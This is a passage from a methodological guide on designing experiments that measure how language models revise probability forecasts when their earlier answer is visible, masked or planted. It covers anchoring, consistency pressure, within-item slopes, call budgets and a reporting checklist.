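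Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends it for "many" applications. The balance depends on the size of the study, because more data reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 and asking once gives a standard error of 0.04. If asking twice gives a standard error of 0.02 and a bias of 0.02, its typical error is 0.028, compared with 0.04 for asking once. With four times as many people, the typical errors are 0.022 for asking twice and 0.020 for asking once. A researcher who can draw thousands of answers from a model, with the same items in every condition, therefore has less reason than a survey researcher to accept the bias.

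Another difference is that people can forget their first answer, while a language model has it in its context word for word. In one of their studies, Clifford and colleagues found that many people whose answer had changed believed that it hadn't, which suggested that people can't remain consistent with answers they have forgotten. In the larger comparison, the shrinkage was 54% among people who correctly reported whether and how their answer had changed, and only 2% among the rest. Jordan and colleagues call this only suggestive, because they measured recall after the treatment, and the treatment itself affected who recalled correctly. If memory does cause the shrinkage, a model with its prior in context resembles the people who remembered.

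Putting more questions between the two measurements didn't reduce the shrinkage. It grew slightly, by about 1.4% of the average effect for each unit of survey content. Asking a model unrelated questions before the verdict may not help either, since the prior stays in the context.

### Why a pilot that finds nothing isn't enough

A small pilot that finds no significant difference between conversations with and without the prior question does not justify asking for priors in every conversation from then on. Liu and Zhang (2026) show why in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. They reanalysed a survey in which each person rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. Using both answers instead of only the first reduced the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. But the first question may affect the answer to the second, and if that carryover differs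 between the two orders, it biases the estimate by half the difference.

Researchers usually test for such a difference and use both answers if the test finds none. Liu and Zhang made order matter by lowering the second answers in one of the two groups by 0.20 on a three-point scale, and the test still did not detect a difference. They prove that under mild conditions this test has less power than the test for the treatment effect. Confidence intervals based on the two-step procedure are typically too narrow. One common analysis of the Solomon design, outlined in MRC CBU's *Solomon's four group design*, similarly tests for interactions first and combines the pretested and unpretested groups if it finds none.

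Liu and Zhang recommend giving a substantive reason why the carryover should be equal, and reporting how large a difference would overturn the conclusion. Suppose a study with visible priors subtracts the stated prior twice and finds A = 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 0.11. A boost towards a favourable first answer adds twice its size to A, so correcting for a boost of 0.055 in log-odds, a little more than one percentage point near 50%, would bring the lower end of the interval to zero. Reporting that figure lets readers judge whether such a boost is plausible.

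### Five conditions and three kinds of evidence

*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) advises economists who give people a fact and measure how their beliefs change. To check for anchoring, it suggests showing people irrelevant numbers and measuring the effect on their posteriors. It also suggests asking some questions on a different scale or in words, and repeating the survey a few weeks later, when any anchoring should have faded and consistency is less of a concern. The paper discusses giving the control group different information, because receiving any information can have side effects.

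Most of this also applies to language models. Neutral evidence can serve as the control group's information, and a planted number can serve as the irrelevant anchor. The researcher can remove the earlier answer by starting a fresh context instead of waiting several weeks, but this also removes the evidence. She has to state the evidence again, so she can't learn whether its effect lasts.

The full design crosses five conditions with favourable, unfavourable and neutral evidence. The table gives the text that comes before the evidence and the results for an invented model. The model's prior is 50% on average, and its evidence coefficients are 0.99 and 0.80. Any number presented as its own pulls its posterior with w = 0.24, while a number from another source pulls it with w = 0.10. The planted number is 40% in half of the conversations and 60% in the rest, and the table averages over the two.

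| Condition | Text before the evidence | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior not asked | None | 73% | 31% | 50% | 0.19 |
| Prior asked and masked | First question, "[answer recorded]" | 73% | 31% | 50% | 0.19 |
| Prior asked and visible | First question, the model's own reply | 68% | 35% | 50% | 0.14 |
| Number inserted as the model's own | First question, planted reply "40%" or "60%" | 68% | 35% | 50% | 0.14 |
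| Same number from someone else | First question, "[answer recorded]", "Another copy of this model answered 40%" or "60%" | 71% | 33% | 50% | 0.17 |

The researcher calculates A in each condition from its own neutral answers, which removes any constant shift in that condition.

She can also use the planted numbers to measure how steeply the posterior rises with the prior. After a favourable verdict, this model answers 70.0% if its planted prior was 60% and 65.8% if it was 40%. The posteriors differ by 0.19 in log-odds and the planted priors by 0.81, so the slope is 0.24. When the number comes from another copy of the model, the posteriors are 71.7% and 70.1%, and the slope is 0.10. Consistency pressure accounts for the difference of 0.14 between the slopes.

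| Effect | Contrast | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|
| Being asked, without the number | Masked minus not asked | None if it shifts all three answers equally |
| Seeing one's own reply | Visible minus masked | Multiplies A by 1-w if the pull is equal after good and bad news |
| Anchoring | Slope on a number from someone else | Multiplies A by 1 minus this slope |
| Consistency pressure | Slope on the model's own planted number minus slope on someone else's | Shrinks A further, or changes its sign if the model resists evidence against its answer |

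The difference between visible and not-asked conversations is the total effect of asking first, and it equals the sum of the first two contrasts.

The wording of the last condition matters because another copy of this model is as good a source as the model itself, whereas the accuracy of the other model in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues was unknown. But the number appears in the user's message instead of the model's reply. To check whether this placement matters, the researcher can mask the reply in both conditions and write "Your earlier answer was 60%" in one of them. To separate pure anchoring from a sensible use of another copy's opinion, she needs a sixth condition that describes the number as random.

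Planted numbers also reveal resistance, which could otherwise be mistaken for an asymmetry. If the pull after neutral evidence is 0.25, the earlier model that resists evidence against its first answer has an A of 0.27 with a planted 60% and -0.27 with a planted 40%. The average is zero, which is correct. A true asymmetry would give A the same sign for planted numbers above and below 50%, so the researcher should calculate A separately for these two groups before she averages.

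### The slope within one item

Even without planted numbers, repeated conversations about a single item contain information that a regression across items misses. The researcher runs the vaccine conversation many times with the same verdict, subtracts the average prior and the average posterior from the individual values, and regresses the remainders on each other:

L1 - average L1 = w·(L0 - average L0) + noise

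In separate contexts, this *within-item slope* should be zero. A slope that differs reliably from zero points to a fault in the procedure, such as reused replies, an active memory feature or a change of model partway through.

In one dialogue, the slope measures how much the posterior depends on the prior stated in the transcript. If the slope is 0, the model gives the same posteriors whatever it said first, and if it is 1, each extra point of log-odds in the stated prior adds one point to the log-odds of the posterior. A regression across items can't measure this, because items with high priors would have high posteriors even if the model never saw its first answer.

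The slope also gives an estimate of w, which the pull model was missing. With one dialogue per item, many combinations of b, c and w could produce the estimated coefficients of 0.82 and 0.48. If repeated dialogues give a within-item slope of 0.4, then b = (0.82 - 0.4)/0.6 = 0.7 and c = 0.48/0.6 = 0.8, the model's true values in that example. The calculation assumes that the weighted average describes the pull correctly, so a researcher should check the result against masked conversations on some of the items.

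### Why plant a number

A model's first reply often contains an argument as well as a number, and either can move the posterior. The within-item slope can't separate their effects, because conversations with low priors also tend to contain pessimistic arguments. Masking removes the whole reply, so comparing visible with masked conversations can't separate them either. If the researcher instead plants a randomly assigned number without an argument, differences in the posterior between conversations with 40% and those with 60% can only come from the number or from chance.

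When the model replies with only a number and the context keeps no hidden reasoning, random sampling assigns the priors in much the same way. But the researcher can't choose the values, and if the model answers 50% nine times out of ten, there is little variation to learn from.

The main objection is that the model may detect that it didn't give the answer attributed to it, and its posterior would then only show how it responds to an odd transcript. In the even-number test by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B abandoned most of the false answers, but it might have corrected its own mistakes in the same way.

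The objection has little force when the planted number is one the model might have given. Suppose the model answers "60%" in three out of ten fresh contexts. A transcript with a planted "60%" is identical, token for token, to the ones those three runs produced, so the model can't detect the insertion and its posteriors come from the same distribution. If the planted number is "5%", which the model would almost never give, the transcript contains evidence that something is wrong. The insertion can also be detectable if the provider normally keeps hidden reasoning in the context and the planted reply has none.

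A researcher can therefore take her planted numbers from the priors that the model gave for the same item in other conversations, though the narrower range makes the slope less precise. She could instead use a wide range and check whether distant numbers shift the posterior as much, in proportion, as near ones. Haaland and colleagues mention that many studies ask participants what they think the study's purpose is. The researcher can run a similar check by asking the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether it wrote the earlier answer. A "no" would be informative, but a "yes" might only mean that the model accepts what the transcript implies.

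### The number of calls

Five conditions, three kinds of evidence, 100 items and ten draws per cell require 5 × 3 × 100 × 10 = 15,000 posteriors. The visible and masked conversations also need first answers. Ten per item are enough, because the researcher can branch each one into six conversations, visible or masked with each kind of evidence. This adds 1,000 calls, instead of the 6,000 needed if every conversation had its own first answer, for a total of 16,000 calls per model. The same 1,000 first answers serve as the separate-context priors, because the model gave them in response to the prior question alone.

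This budget is enough to measure the pull well. If single answers have a noise variance of 0.05, as in the earlier vaccine example, the standard error of the slope is about 0.01 for planted numbers of 40% and 60%, and about 0.02 for the model's own stated priors. The consistency pressure of 0.14 would be ten standard errors from zero.

The effect on the asymmetry is much harder to detect. The standard error of A is about 0.017 in each condition, and about 0.024 for the difference between two conditions. In the example, the visible prior lowers A by 0.046, less than two standard errors, so a study of this size would often miss it. Because neutral answers count twice in A, doubling the draws in the neutral cells alone reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.020, which takes another 5,000 calls. These standard errors include only sampling noise. If the visible prior affects some items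 more strongly than others, the researcher needs more items.

### Choosing a design and reporting it

Few studies need all 15 cells. The table lists the conditions needed to answer some common questions. The count is for ten draws per cell and all three kinds of evidence, and it includes any first answers.

| Research question | Conditions | Calls for 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| How does an assistant revise a forecast it has just given? | Prior visible, with the assistant's full replies | 4,000 |
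| How much does evidence change the forecast in a fresh prompt? | Prior not asked, compared with priors from fresh contexts | 4,000 |
| Does good news count for more than bad news when no earlier answer is visible? | Prior not asked | 3,000 |
| How much of a same-dialogue result comes from the visible reply? | Prior visible and prior masked | 7,000 |
| Does the model defend its own answer or follow any number? | Number inserted as its own and number from someone else | 6,000 |

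A paper on belief updating should give enough detail for readers to tell which of these questions it answers:

- one complete transcript for each condition, up to the point where the model states its posterior, including the system prompt
- the model version, the dates of the calls, the temperature and reasoning settings, and whether the provider keeps hidden reasoning in the context
- the number of items and of draws per cell, whether the averages are of probabilities or of log-odds, and what the researchers did with answers of 0% and 100%
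- where λ comes from, and how and when the researchers decided which evidence was favourable
- the spread of the priors within items and across items, since their ratio determines the attenuation
- the within-item slope, including in separate contexts, where it should be zero
- b, c and A for every condition, with standard errors clustered by item, and A separately for priors above and below 50%
- the size of the boost or prompt offset that would reduce the reported asymmetry to zero
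- the individual answers, labelled by item, condition and conversation, so that others can repeat the analysis with a different baseline
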